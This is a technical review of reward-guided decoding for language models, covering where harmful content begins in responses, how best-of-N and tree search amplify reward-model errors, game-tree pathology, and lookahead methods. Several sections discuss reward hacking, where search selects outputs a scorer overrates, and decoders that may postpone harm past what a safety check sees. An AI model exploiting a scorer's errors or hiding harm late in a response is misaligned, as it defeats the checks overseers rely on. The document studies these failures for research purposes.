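In the largest recent comparison, published in July 2026 and using 1,024 prompts, Chittepu and colleagues found that all the token-by-token methods were less harmful than the unguided model but also less helpful. Among the methods that leave the base model unchanged, best-of-N with a calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS did poorly, and the best token-by-token method used a trained value function. They attribute this gap to how each method scores prefixes, which is reasonable, but they didn't run a test that changed only the scorer.

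A response can also contain little harm because it is short. When Ji and colleagues added a safety penalty to ARGS, the answers were safe but earned very poor rewards because most were very short. A short answer has less room for late harm, so if guided responses are shorter, their total harm may fall even though each additional sentence is as risky as before, or riskier.

None of these tests can show whether steering postpones harmful content, because they report only one figure for the whole response. The length limits can also hide harm that would come later. Li and colleagues stopped responses after 128 tokens, so any harm that would have begun at token 200 never appeared.

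### Where in a response harm begins

Given certain assumptions about the reward model, the way reward-guided decoders choose prefixes implies that they postpone harmful content. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing where harm begins in guided and unguided responses.

Researchers have measured where harm begins in unguided responses, and their results seem to conflict. Kavumba and colleagues used 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where harm starts, and in 91% of them it was the first sentence. But in *Kelp* (2025), which used a language model to find the first harmful word, harm usually followed a harmless stretch, and the first harmful word was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of cases.

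Both can be true because many first sentences are longer than ten words, and Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence typically begins with neutral wording. The two papers also used different responses. Li, Sheng and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly through harmful responses, which averaged about 420 words. This doesn't show where harm begins, since a response can be harmful from the first sentence to the last.

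If most harm is visible by the end of the first sentence, a decoder that scores the first 32 tokens will often have harm to detect. Late harm would then be a small share of the harm before steering but a large share of what remains afterwards, even if the decoder did not select for it.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 unguided responses are harmful, 180 of them from the first sentence and 20 only later. A decoder redraws every response with a harmful first sentence until that sentence is harmless. Of the 820 unguided responses with harmless first sentences, 20 turned harmful later, or 2.4%, so a guided set of 1,000 will contain about 24 harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the share of them that turn harmful after the first sentence rises from 10% to 100%. A researcher who reported only the average position of harm would wrongly conclude that steering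 had postponed it.

### An experiment that would show postponement

A convincing experiment would compare where harm begins in guided and unguided responses with the same final reward. The rewards need to match because, besides changing the order of content, steering may make responses longer or more compliant, and a reward model may score such responses higher even when it evaluates them in full.

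Researchers could take a few hundred prompts to which the base model sometimes gives harmful answers and let responses run to their natural end. They would then match each guided response with an unguided response to the same prompt that has nearly the same final reward. If ordinary samples score too low, they could use best-of-N to find a match. They should also report the rates of harm before matching, because if the reward model penalises late harm, matching on reward will hide part of any increase in total harm.

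People who don't know which method produced a response would then mark the first harmful sentence. Software could do part of this work. The training labels for *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026), a safety classifier, record the token where harm starts and whether the response was harmful from the first token or became harmful later. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that in nearly 86% of cases, the first token its streaming classifier flagged was in the sentence that people had marked. But Qwen3Guard was one of the two classifiers that fired too early in the *NExT-Guard* comparison. A classifier that places harm too early could hide the delay that the experiment is meant to detect, so people would have to check a sample.

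The main result would be a rate for each stretch of, say, 50 tokens:

rate = responses in which harm begins in this stretch / responses that reached it without harm

This corresponds to the last column of the table for A and B. It avoids the mistake in the example with 1,000 responses, and it isn't distorted if one method writes shorter answers, because a response counts only in the stretches it reaches. If the decoder were postponing harm, its rate would be lower than that of the matched responses at the start and higher later. If the early rate fell and the later rates stayed the same, the decoder would only be removing visible harm. If best-of-N also had higher late rates than ordinary sampling, the reward model's judgement of complete responses would be at least part of the cause.

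The experiment would need far more than 200 responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in late harm from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,060 responses with harmless openings for each method. They would need more if they drew several responses from each prompt, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

A second experiment could test the selection step directly. When the decoder chooses, researchers would save the prefix it keeps and those it rejects, then exclude any that already contain harm. The base model would finish each remaining prefix many times without steering. If the kept prefixes turned harmful more often than the rejected ones, the decoder would be selecting for harm that appears later. In the invented example, the rates would be 30% for the kept prefixes and zero for the rejected ones. Real differences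 would probably be much smaller, and the rejected prefixes could even turn harmful more often.

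## Does searching harder correct the scorer's errors or amplify them?

When a decoder samples more candidates, it is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that its scorer overrates. Because it keeps the candidate with the highest score, the outcome depends on how accurate the scorer is, especially among the highest-scoring candidates.

### Keeping the best of many noisy scores

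Suppose that scores and true values are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average true value rises in a straight line with the score. Let ρ be the correlation between them and σ the standard deviation of the true values. If the decoder keeps the highest-scoring of k independent candidates, the expected gain over a random candidate is

gain = ρ · σ · m(k)

Here m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. The winner's expected score is m(k) standard deviations above the average score, but its expected true value is only ρ × m(k) standard deviations above the average value.

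| Candidates | Rise in score | True gain with ρ = 0.2 | True gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

If the score has a correlation of 0.2 with the true value, choosing the highest-scoring of 40 candidates raises the score by 2.16 standard deviations but the true value by only 0.43. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much compute and roughly doubles the gain in true value. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 increases that gain more, even with only 10 candidates.

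The winner's score also exaggerates how good the winner is. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.2 between score and true value means noise accounts for 96% of the variance in scores (1 − 0.2²) and 96% of the winner's expected lead in score over the average candidate. A developer who treated that whole lead as real improvement would overestimate the improvement by a factor of 25.

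### Why more candidates can make the result worse

In this model, extra candidates always help a little, because the gain rises with k whenever ρ is positive. Real scorers can behave much worse at the extremes. Suppose that one candidate in 100 contains an oddity, perhaps a repeated phrase, that earns an enormous score whatever the quality of the text, and that the correlation is still 0.2 for the rest. The chance of drawing at least one odd candidate is 10% with 10 samples, 33% with 40 and 99% with 512. The average true gain is then about 0.28, 0.29 and almost zero, respectively. If the odd candidates are also worse than average, a user would do better with a single random sample than with the highest-scoring of 512.

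When a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve, so a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The errors don't need heavy tails to cause this, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show for questions with a checkable answer. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have bell-shaped scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse. The two maxima draw level at roughly

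n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the turning point depends heavily on how much the wrong answers' scores vary. It is near 260 samples when their standard deviation is 1.3 and near 7 when it is 1.5. A developer could easily miss such a small difference in spread. Correct answers can also score lower on average but vary more, in which case best-of-N does worse with a few samples and better with many.

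Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a decline. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, picked one with an ordinary reward model, and checked whether it was correct:

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
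| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, a search through 512 answers almost always selected a wrong one. The reward model scored only finished answers, so scoring unfinished text did not cause this failure. A decoder that scores prefixes has this problem too, in addition to the errors that come from scoring unfinished text.

The penalty in the last column lowers the scores of unusual answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal state. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it learned from, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. The penalty had to be heavy to help much. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with 512 samples, a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy from 71.2% to only 72.5%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 81.0%.

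Choosing the most typical answer, without using any reward, beat the reward model on all three tests. It also beat the combination on the two tests whose questions were unlike the network's training questions. This result may not carry over to open-ended writing, where the best response could well be unusual.

Another way to limit the damage is to select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that provably removes reward hacking, but acknowledges that the variant may be too conservative in practice. Any such method gives up some good, high-scoring candidates to avoid overrated ones.

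### Choosing one step at a time

Selecting block by block can multiply the benefit of a scorer. Suppose that a response has T blocks, and that its true value is the sum of T independent contributions with equal spread. Each block then has a standard deviation of σ/√T. If the decoder chooses each block from k candidates, and ρ is now the correlation between score and value within a block, the gains add up to

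gain = T · ρ · (σ/√T) · m(k) = √T · ρ · σ · m(k)

Best-of-k writes the same number of tokens, but its gain lacks the factor √T. With four blocks, the stepwise decoder matches best-of-k when its block scores have half the correlation that best-of-k gets from complete responses. This helps explain why steering looks attractive even with a poor scorer.

The calculation assumes that the choice of one block doesn't affect the value of later ones, but in real text each choice fixes the starting point for the next. An opening that accepts a false premise, for example, limits everything after it. If each of 128 tokens had a 2% chance of making a good response unreachable, the chance of avoiding every such mistake would be only 7.5%. Most tokens surely carry less risk than that, and a language model can sometimes correct itself, but a decoder that keeps a single prefix can't go back and change an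 earlier choice.

The scorer's errors may also grow as decoding proceeds. A decoder that prefers overrated text adds more and more of it to the prefix, and the scorer then evaluates candidates that all begin with that prefix. If reward models are least reliable on unusual text, as Yu and colleagues assume, the decoder is moving towards prefixes that are harder to score accurately. Best-of-N selects by score only once, while a token-by-token decoder does so at every token.

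### What happened when tree search used prefix scores

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues tested how much these problems matter for TreeBoN, their tree-search method. It writes 128 openings, keeps the 32 with the highest scores, writes four continuations of each, and repeats the last two steps until the responses have four segments. An ordinary reward model then chooses among the 128 results. They compared TreeBoN with best-of-128, which generates the same number of tokens, running each method three times on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts and having GPT-4 judge the responses.

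When the ordinary reward model also scored the prefixes, the tree search won between 50.5% and 53.0% of the comparisons. The standard error was about 2.9 points, so the search had no clear advantage over best-of-N.

TreeBoN did better with a score taken from a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on preference comparisons. The score measures how much this training raised or lowered the probability of each token:

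score(prefix) = Σ (1/position) · log( trained probability / original probability )

The factor 1/position gives early tokens the most weight. Qiu and colleagues tried two such models. Their win rates against best-of-N were:

| Maximum length | Ordinary reward model | DPO model | SFR model, also trained by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 tokens | 50.5% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| 384 tokens | 51.7% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
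| 576 tokens | 51.3% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 768 tokens | 53.0% | 51.3% | 58.2% |

The DPO model learned from preferences that the same ordinary reward model had generated. Its better results therefore required only a more useful way to apply those judgements to prefixes, not a better source of judgements.

But the tree search doesn't account for all of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues also used the DPO model's weighted score to pick a complete response in best-of-N, without a tree. At 192 tokens, this method won 58.5% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-N. Without the position weights it won 64.9%, slightly more than the tree search. The tree search did clearly better at 384 tokens, winning 62.2% of comparisons, against 52.2% and 51.3% for the two versions without a tree.

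The lead shrank with length on all four general datasets they tested. They didn't isolate the cause, but a possible clue is that the win rate of best-of-N with the unweighted DPO score fell from 64.9% at 192 tokens to 39.3% at 768. Qiu and colleagues say DPO scores are comparable only between responses of the same length, and with a higher token limit, more responses probably end on their own at different lengths. The number of segments also stayed at four, so each segment grew from 48 to 192 tokens and the search had fewer chances per token to change course.

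TreeBoN's designers also compared several methods at a smaller budget, about 3,000 tokens per prompt for responses of up to 192 tokens. Against best-of-N, Speculative Rejection won 49.7% of comparisons, Cascade Reward Sampling 51.0% and TreeBoN 63.2%. These results are for 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and the designers were testing their own method.

### When looking deeper makes a game program worse

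Game researchers found a related problem around 1980. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, searching more moves ahead with minimax makes a program's choice more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology. They had assumed that deeper search improves a program's choices.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) analyses a simple example, a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid with a random one or zero in each square. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until a single square remains. If that square holds a one, the player who moved last wins. The obvious static evaluation is the number of ones still on the board.

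With 15 moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose a winning move over a losing one 58.8% of the time. This fell to 53.8% when it looked ten moves ahead, and to 50.1%, about chance, when it looked 13 ahead. At 14 it rose to 100%, because with one move left the count shows exactly who has won. The count becomes much more accurate as the game goes on, so up to a depth of 13, the deeper searches chose worse moves even though they used better evaluations.

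Minimax causes this by taking the highest or lowest of several noisy estimates at every level. In Nau's idealised games, where the errors are independent, all the available moves tend to receive the same value after enough levels, so the program has to choose among them at random.

More options per turn make the problem worse. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) simulated Pearl's game with seven moves left. With two options per turn, searching five moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 76.2% to 81.1%. With five options, it lowered the share from 59.4% to 53.8%.

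Chess programs benefit from deeper search, so researchers looked for a property of chess that Pearl's game lacks. Nau proposed that neighbouring chess positions resemble each other because one move changes only a little. To test this, Nau built a version of Pearl's game where each move adds or subtracts one point and the final square depends on the total. In this version, with five options per turn, deeper search raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.8%.

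According to Nau's summary, Pearl found that the evaluation error must fall by more than half with every extra level to avoid the pathology. Pearl also found that the pathology disappears if some lines end early, as chess games do in checkmate. Abramson (1985) found experimental support for this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*. A program that could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree got worse with depth, while one that could also recognise them higher up did not.

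Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later combined these explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). The pathology is worst when there are many options, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. It is mostly absent from ordinary chess, but it does occur in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah.

Nau also tried replacing minimax with a rule, suggested by Pearl, that treats each evaluation as an independent probability of winning and combines these probabilities. The rule chose correctly more often than minimax in the pathological games and about equally often in the others. But in a 3,200-game tournament, it won only slightly more games than minimax.

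### Traps in search by sampling

Monte Carlo tree search, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, explores promising moves more often instead of examining every move to a fixed depth. It scores each position by the average result of the lines that passed through it. This average can hide a trap, a position that looks good but that the opponent can win within a few moves. If 29 of the opponent's replies lead to a win for the searching player (+1) and one leads to a loss (−1), the average is +0.93, but a competent opponent will choose the reply that leads to the loss. The search should eventually concentrate on that reply, but this can take a very long time.

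Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show that extra search can make this method worse too. They built artificial games in which they could adjust the share of moves that turn a won position into a lost one. They prove that in the extreme case, where every move but one loses, more search can lead to a worse choice of move even with a perfect evaluation. The proof requires the search to explore very widely. For a search of 100 positions, the exploration constant must be at least about 330, while the standard formula uses about 1.4. In experiments, they also found that more search can worsen the choice in a range of other games from this family.

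If the base model writes the rest of the text unaided, the average score across its possible continuations is the correct expected value, because there is no opponent to pick out the one bad continuation in 30.

Looking further ahead can hurt even without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes this pathology as a practical problem for programs that find routes, whereas in minimax research it had mainly appeared in theoretical analyses. Researchers don't agree on what prevents it. Estimates that never overestimate the remaining distance prevented it in small artificial trees, but the opposite kind of estimate worked in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game.

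Text has some of the features that protect chess from game-tree pathology. Two prefixes that share all but their last few words usually have similar prospects, and reward scores can take a huge number of values. But a decoder may consider dozens of candidates at each step, which makes pathology more likely. The similarity between prefixes also causes a problem, because when candidates barely differ in true value, noise in the scores decides most of the choices. Nobody has shown that a decoder suffers from game-tree pathology in the strict sense, and most of the decoders described here don't use minimax. Still, the game results show that a bigger search can be worse even when the scorer is moderately accurate, so developers need to test whether searching more helps.

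### When more search does help

More samples help when the scorer makes no errors, as when a program checks an answer exactly. If a model answers correctly one time in ten, 40 attempts include at least one correct answer 98.5% of the time, and the chance of finding none falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Yano and colleagues show that with a learned scorer, the chance of failure generally falls much more slowly, even in the favourable case where correct answers dominate the highest scores.

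Search through unfinished responses can help when the scorer learned to judge individual steps. Qiu and colleagues ran TreeBoN on GSM8K with a process reward model for mathematics. With a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of the problems, compared with 43.7% for best-of-128, presumably because it found solutions short enough to fit. With a limit of 384 tokens, best-of-128 solved 97.3%, which left almost no room for improvement, and TreeBoN solved 95.7%.

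Quamar and colleagues found larger gains in 2025 with a similar scorer and a budget equal to 30 full responses. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, their block-by-block search had a win rate of 77.2%, against 53.7% for best-of-30. The advantage was smaller for models with more training: about 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for a version fine-tuned on example answers, and 4 for a version also trained on preferences. This fits the idea that search helps most when good responses are possible but rare. This budget is also far below the 512 samples at which Yu and colleagues saw accuracy collapse, so the gains might not last with a larger search.

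Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop before the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores of the answers sampled so far and assumes the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It then calculates n* and stops sampling early if the other curve is wider. The rule depends on correct answers having the higher mean score, which the program can't check.

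A developer with an independent judge can find the turning point by plotting the judge's ratings against the number of candidates. The reward model's own scores can't show it, because adding candidates to a best-of-N search never lowers the highest score.

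## Does it help to wait for a stable point or to look ahead?

Quiescence search made chess scores more reliable without changing how programs calculated them. A decoder with an ordinary reward model can try something similar by waiting for a suitable point in the text before scoring, or by writing some way ahead and using the result to judge the prefix.

### Cascade Reward Sampling step by step

Cascade Reward Sampling waits until the base model is uncertain about the next token. Li and colleagues measure that uncertainty by entropy:

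entropy = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that token v comes next. Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and about 3.0 when 20 tokens are equally likely. The cut-off was 3.0 for LLaMA-7B. For Mistral-7B it was 2.0, which is the entropy of about seven equally likely tokens. The reasoning is that a model can usually predict the words inside a phrase but not the first word of the next one.

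The decoder then repeats four steps until the response ends:

1. The base model writes until the entropy of the next token reaches the cut-off, or until the segment is about 32 tokens long.
2. The reward model scores the response so far, including the new segment.
3. The program accepts the segment with probability min(1, exp((score − threshold)/β)).
4. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same place. After an acceptance, the segment is final and the next one begins.

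The reward threshold rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes score higher on average. It starts halfway between the score of the prompt alone and a target reward, then rises linearly to the target. With LLaMA-7B, the target was 8.5 and β was 0.7. If the prompt alone scores 2.5, the threshold starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 after 64 of 128 tokens. At that point, the program always accepts a segment that brings the score to 7.2. It has a 37% chance of accepting one that brings the score to 6.3, and a 2% chance of accepting one that brings it to 4.2.

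This rule treats every segment above the threshold alike, so it is less likely to pick the most overrated candidate than a rule that keeps the best of many. But it never revisits a segment it has accepted. If every continuation of that segment scores five points below the threshold, the program will redraw more than a thousand times on average before it accepts one.

Accepting some segments that score below the threshold saves a lot of computation. When Li and colleagues accepted only segments above the threshold, the average reward rose from 8.71 to 9.01, but each response took 1,137 model runs instead of 779.

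### Entropy, sentence ends and fixed blocks

Cutting at full stops is simpler than cutting where entropy is high. In Li and colleagues' test using Mistral-7B, it also gave a higher average reward, 13.44 against 12.17, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated its responses slightly higher. It took 54% more model runs, probably because sentences are longer than entropy segments, so each rejection discards more text. On this evidence, cutting at high entropy reduces computation but doesn't explain the quality of the responses.

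Another of their results suggests that the exact cutting point affects the reward model's scores more than an outside judge's ratings. To process four prompts at once, they ended all four segments at the same token, chosen using the batch's average entropy. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, but GPT-4's rating fell only from 7.66 to 7.48.

Quamar and colleagues go further and conclude that fixed-length blocks are enough. They base this on the correlation between partial and final scores, which is open to the doubts already described. Their decoder also compares candidates of equal length, so it doesn't need a threshold that rises with length.

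Another option is to train the reward model on segments. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, cut each training response at high-entropy points, scored every segment, and applied the usual preference loss to the average of the segment scores. Scores in the middle of a response therefore affect the loss, but only through the average, so segment scores of 2 and 4 fit a preference exactly as well as 4 and 2.

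Yin and colleagues used their scores to train a language model rather than to steer one. They found they had to adjust the scores for position because both the average and the spread varied along the response. They modelled each as a linear function of the logarithm of the position. Cascade Reward Sampling corrects only for the average, using a linear function of the position itself.

### Is a high-entropy point quiet?

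Chess gives some support to the entropy rule. Just after a queen takes a defended pawn, the static score is badly wrong, and the next move is easy to predict because almost any player would take the queen. When the exchange is over, the player has many reasonable moves. Entropy is therefore lower when the score is unreliable than when the position is quiet, as the rule assumes.

The match fails in text because entropy measures how many ways the wording could continue, whether or not the choice affects the reward. After "My name is", hundreds of names are possible, so entropy is high in the middle of a clause, where little is at stake. After "Is it safe to take both?", the answer may be yes or no, and the wrong one might kill someone. Yet two equally likely tokens have an entropy of only 0.69, far below either of Li and colleagues' cut-offs.

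Scores can also be unstable after a complete thought. "Vaccines cause autism." is a complete sentence, but many different words could follow it, and in the earlier example the next sentence began to refute it. The advice to see a doctor first was also complete, yet 30% of its continuations recommended a dangerous fast.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use the same signal for a different purpose. They steer only at high-entropy tokens, because the base model could continue in several directions there. Li and colleagues score at such points because the text before them is complete. Both reasons can be valid, but if the response could still go several ways, these are hardly stable points at which to score it.

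Hu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which tokens to steer, and entropy worked better overall than random choice, position, or how far back the model's attention reached. For nearly every model, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. The researchers acknowledge that high-entropy tokens aren't always relevant to safety and that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later.

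### Measuring quiet directly

A better equivalent of a quiet position is a prefix whose final reward varies little from one continuation to another. Researchers could measure this variation with the repeated continuations that a fair test of prefix scores already needs. In the earlier example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 4 after prefix P and zero after prefix Q.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove a result that makes the connection with chess more exact. Their reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the value V of a prefix is its chance of success. As the response grows, this value moves up and down until it ends at 1 or 0. They show that

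expected sum of squared future changes in V = V · (1 − V)

The right-hand side is the variance of the final reward. Take a prefix with V = 0.5 whose next step moves V to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, after which the response ends. The first change contributes 0.3² = 0.09. The second, from V to the final reward, contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, so the total is 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5. A low variance therefore means that the value can be expected to change little before the response ends.

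A quiet prefix can still be bad, since one that is certain to end in harm also has no variance. The reward model can also give a low-variance prefix the wrong score. If the base model always follows "Vaccines cause autism." with the same refutation, the final reward is settled, but a score taken after the first sentence is still wrong. The chess position where the queen is about to be lost has the same problem. Kaindl's definition covers such cases because it compares the static score with the result of a deeper search. For text, researchers should also report the gap between the prefix score and the average final reward, which they can calculate from the same continuations.

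Measuring a prefix's success rate takes a lot of compute, but some prefixes need fewer continuations than others. In Zou and colleagues' experiments with an agent that answers questions in several steps, many prefixes had a success rate close to 0 or 1, so further continuations would have added little information. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a method for producing mathematical training data that samples about 20 continuations for a step with a success rate near one half and about 7 for a step that nearly always succeeds or fails. Earlier methods used 16 for every step. The uneven allocation makes sense statistically because the standard error is about 0.11 both for 20 continuations at a success rate of 50% and for 7 at 10%.

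It may be possible to detect instability with less computation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured how much the wording of parallel attempts at simulated household tasks differed after 15 steps, using 100 groups of attempts. The difference within each group had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the variance of the group's final rewards, and the relationship was weaker after only five steps. Differences in wording therefore partly predict differences in outcome, but not well enough to replace scoring the outcomes.

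### Writing on before scoring

A decoder can score a prefix by sampling several rollouts, which are continuations that run to the end of the response, and averaging the rewards of the finished responses. The reward model is then applied only to the kind of text it was trained on. Hariri and colleagues recommend this estimate when learned values are unreliable. They note that the expected reward is the best score for a prefix if the decoder will commit to that prefix and return one continuation.

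Many decoders look only a limited distance ahead to save computation. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) defines this distance as a depth d. At d = 0 the decoder is an ordinary beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable prefixes, and when d reaches the maximum length it searches every possible ending. With a reward model, any depth that stops short of the end leaves the original problem in place, because the model still scores unfinished text, only later in the response.

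RAIN, a 2024 method, applies Monte Carlo tree search to text. The language model evaluates its own text, and the search can rewind to an earlier point. Li and colleagues found that RAIN did about as well as best-of-N. With Mistral-7B, the average reward was 7.64 for RAIN and 7.61 for best-of-N, and the attack success rates on SafeRLHF were 89% and 88%, respectively.

Transfer Q*, also from 2024, looks ahead by having a model already trained on preferences write a continuation from each candidate token. The score therefore estimates how the response would turn out if that better-behaved model finished it. Hu and colleagues retested the method on 100 prompts for each task, using an independent reward model as the judge. On ordinary instructions with Qwen3-1.7B, Transfer Q* averaged −2.94, much better than ARGS at −9.57 but worse than the unsteered model at 1.81. On harmful requests, both methods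 scored better than the unsteered model, with ARGS slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues, who were testing competitors of their own method, attribute the weakness of Transfer Q* to the high variance of its estimates.

The results are better in programming and mathematics. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues keep 16 partial solutions and extend them block by block. From time to time they copy the high-scoring ones and drop the others. When a copied solution still has a low reward, the program proposes a different last block, writes two short rollouts from the old version and two from the new one, and uses them to decide whether to switch. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

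| Test | No steering | Prefix scores only | With lookahead and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | 32.9% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| MATH500, mathematics | 49.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| GPQA, science | 27.8% | 32.3% | 38.4% |

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the lookahead for the improvement in the last column. But the version without lookahead also lacked the replacement step, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance at a bad block. The scorers were also much better suited to unfinished work than an ordinary reward model. Programming scores came partly from running tests on the code, and scores in the other subjects came from process reward models.

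Instead of looking ahead, a decoder can keep earlier prefixes available and return to them. *A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) adapts a classic route-finding algorithm that always extends the most promising prefix found so far, even if it had left that prefix earlier. On mathematics problems, it matched best-of-N and similar methods with up to three times fewer tokens. However, it penalizes each drop in a process reward model's score by the size of the drop, and later rises don't reduce the penalty, so a solution whose score dips and recovers remains at a disadvantage. This may be reasonable for a mathematical error, but it would be a poor rule for the response about variance, whose score dropped at a colon and then began to recover.

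### What lookahead costs and what it misses

Suppose a decoder considers 40 candidates for the next token and writes eight rollouts of 100 tokens from each. That comes to

40 × 8 × 100 = 32,000 tokens

for a single choice. Best-of-N could write 250 complete responses of 128 tokens for the same price. If the decoder did this at every token of a 128-token response, it would write about 4 million tokens. Choosing among whole segments brings the number of choices down to perhaps eight and the total to 256,000. The rollouts for one choice can run in parallel, but the next choice has to wait for them.

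Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use far less compute because they apply lookahead only to weak copies. Even so, their best result, 94% on a subset of HumanEval, took about 144,000 tokens per problem.

A decoder can store its finished rollouts and return the best one if steering produces nothing better. Hariri and colleagues point out that the value of extending a prefix then depends on which responses the decoder has already stored. If it already has a response with a reward of 6, another continuation of Q adds nothing. A continuation of P has an even chance of improving the result by 3, although P has the lower expected reward.

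Eight rollouts are also too few to detect rare harm. If a share h of a prefix's continuations turn harmful, the chance that m independent rollouts are all harmless is

(1 − h)ᵐ

With h = 2% and m = 8 this is 85%, so the decoder usually sees no harm at all.

| Continuations that turn harmful | Chance that eight rollouts miss the harm | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 9 |
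| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 2% | 85% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Running 149 rollouts for each of 40 candidates would take 596,000 tokens per choice. Measuring the variance also takes many rollouts, because a prefix with a 2% risk of disaster shows no disasters in 85% of eight-rollout samples.

The table assumes that every rollout reaches the harmful part and that the reward model detects it. If half of the harmful continuations turn harmful only after the rollout stops, the share of rollouts that show harm falls from 2% to 1%. Eight rollouts then miss the harm 92% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 299 rollouts.

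Lookahead handles the kind of postponement in the weight-loss example much better. Eight rollouts would reveal the danger of the cautious opening 94% of the time, so a decoder that strongly prefers openings with a high risk of late harm can correct itself with moderate extra computation. Lookahead helps much less when harm is rare. Suppose half of the openings carry a 2% risk and the rest carry none. If the decoder discards every opening with a harmful rollout and picks at random from the rest, the average risk falls only from 1% to 0.92%.

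A harmful rollout doesn't prove that a prefix is bad, either. Hariri and colleagues call a partial check sound if it rejects a prefix only when no continuation could succeed, and they note that learned scorers generally don't guarantee this. Rollouts don't guarantee it either. If 10% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, a rule that discards any prefix with at least one harmful rollout in eight would discard it 57% of the time.

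### Looking ahead only where it is needed

Quiescence search is practical in chess because programs extend only the unstable lines. *DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent for text. Its decoder writes a solution in segments and tracks the base model's confidence, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. When a segment's confidence falls into the lowest tenth of its recent range, the decoder discards that segment and writes 64 alternatives. It extends each alternative, ranks them by their average confidence over the extension, and then discards the extensions. The best alternative becomes the main solution. The decoder also completes some of the others and chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions.

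DeepLook intervenes at most twice per problem. In tests of four models on four mathematics competitions, it matched or beat DeepConf-low, a method that filters full solutions by confidence, in 12 of 16 cases while writing 87.3% fewer tokens. Each competition had 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 points. However, the saving in tokens was large in every case.

The accuracy advantage disappeared on GPQA, where a model can be fluent and confident about a false statement. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence can be used to detect instability but not falsehood. Harmful text could also pass, since a model may write dangerous instructions with complete confidence. *AdaDec* (2025), which uses uncertainty to guide lookahead when generating code, also ranks short continuations by the model's own probabilities.

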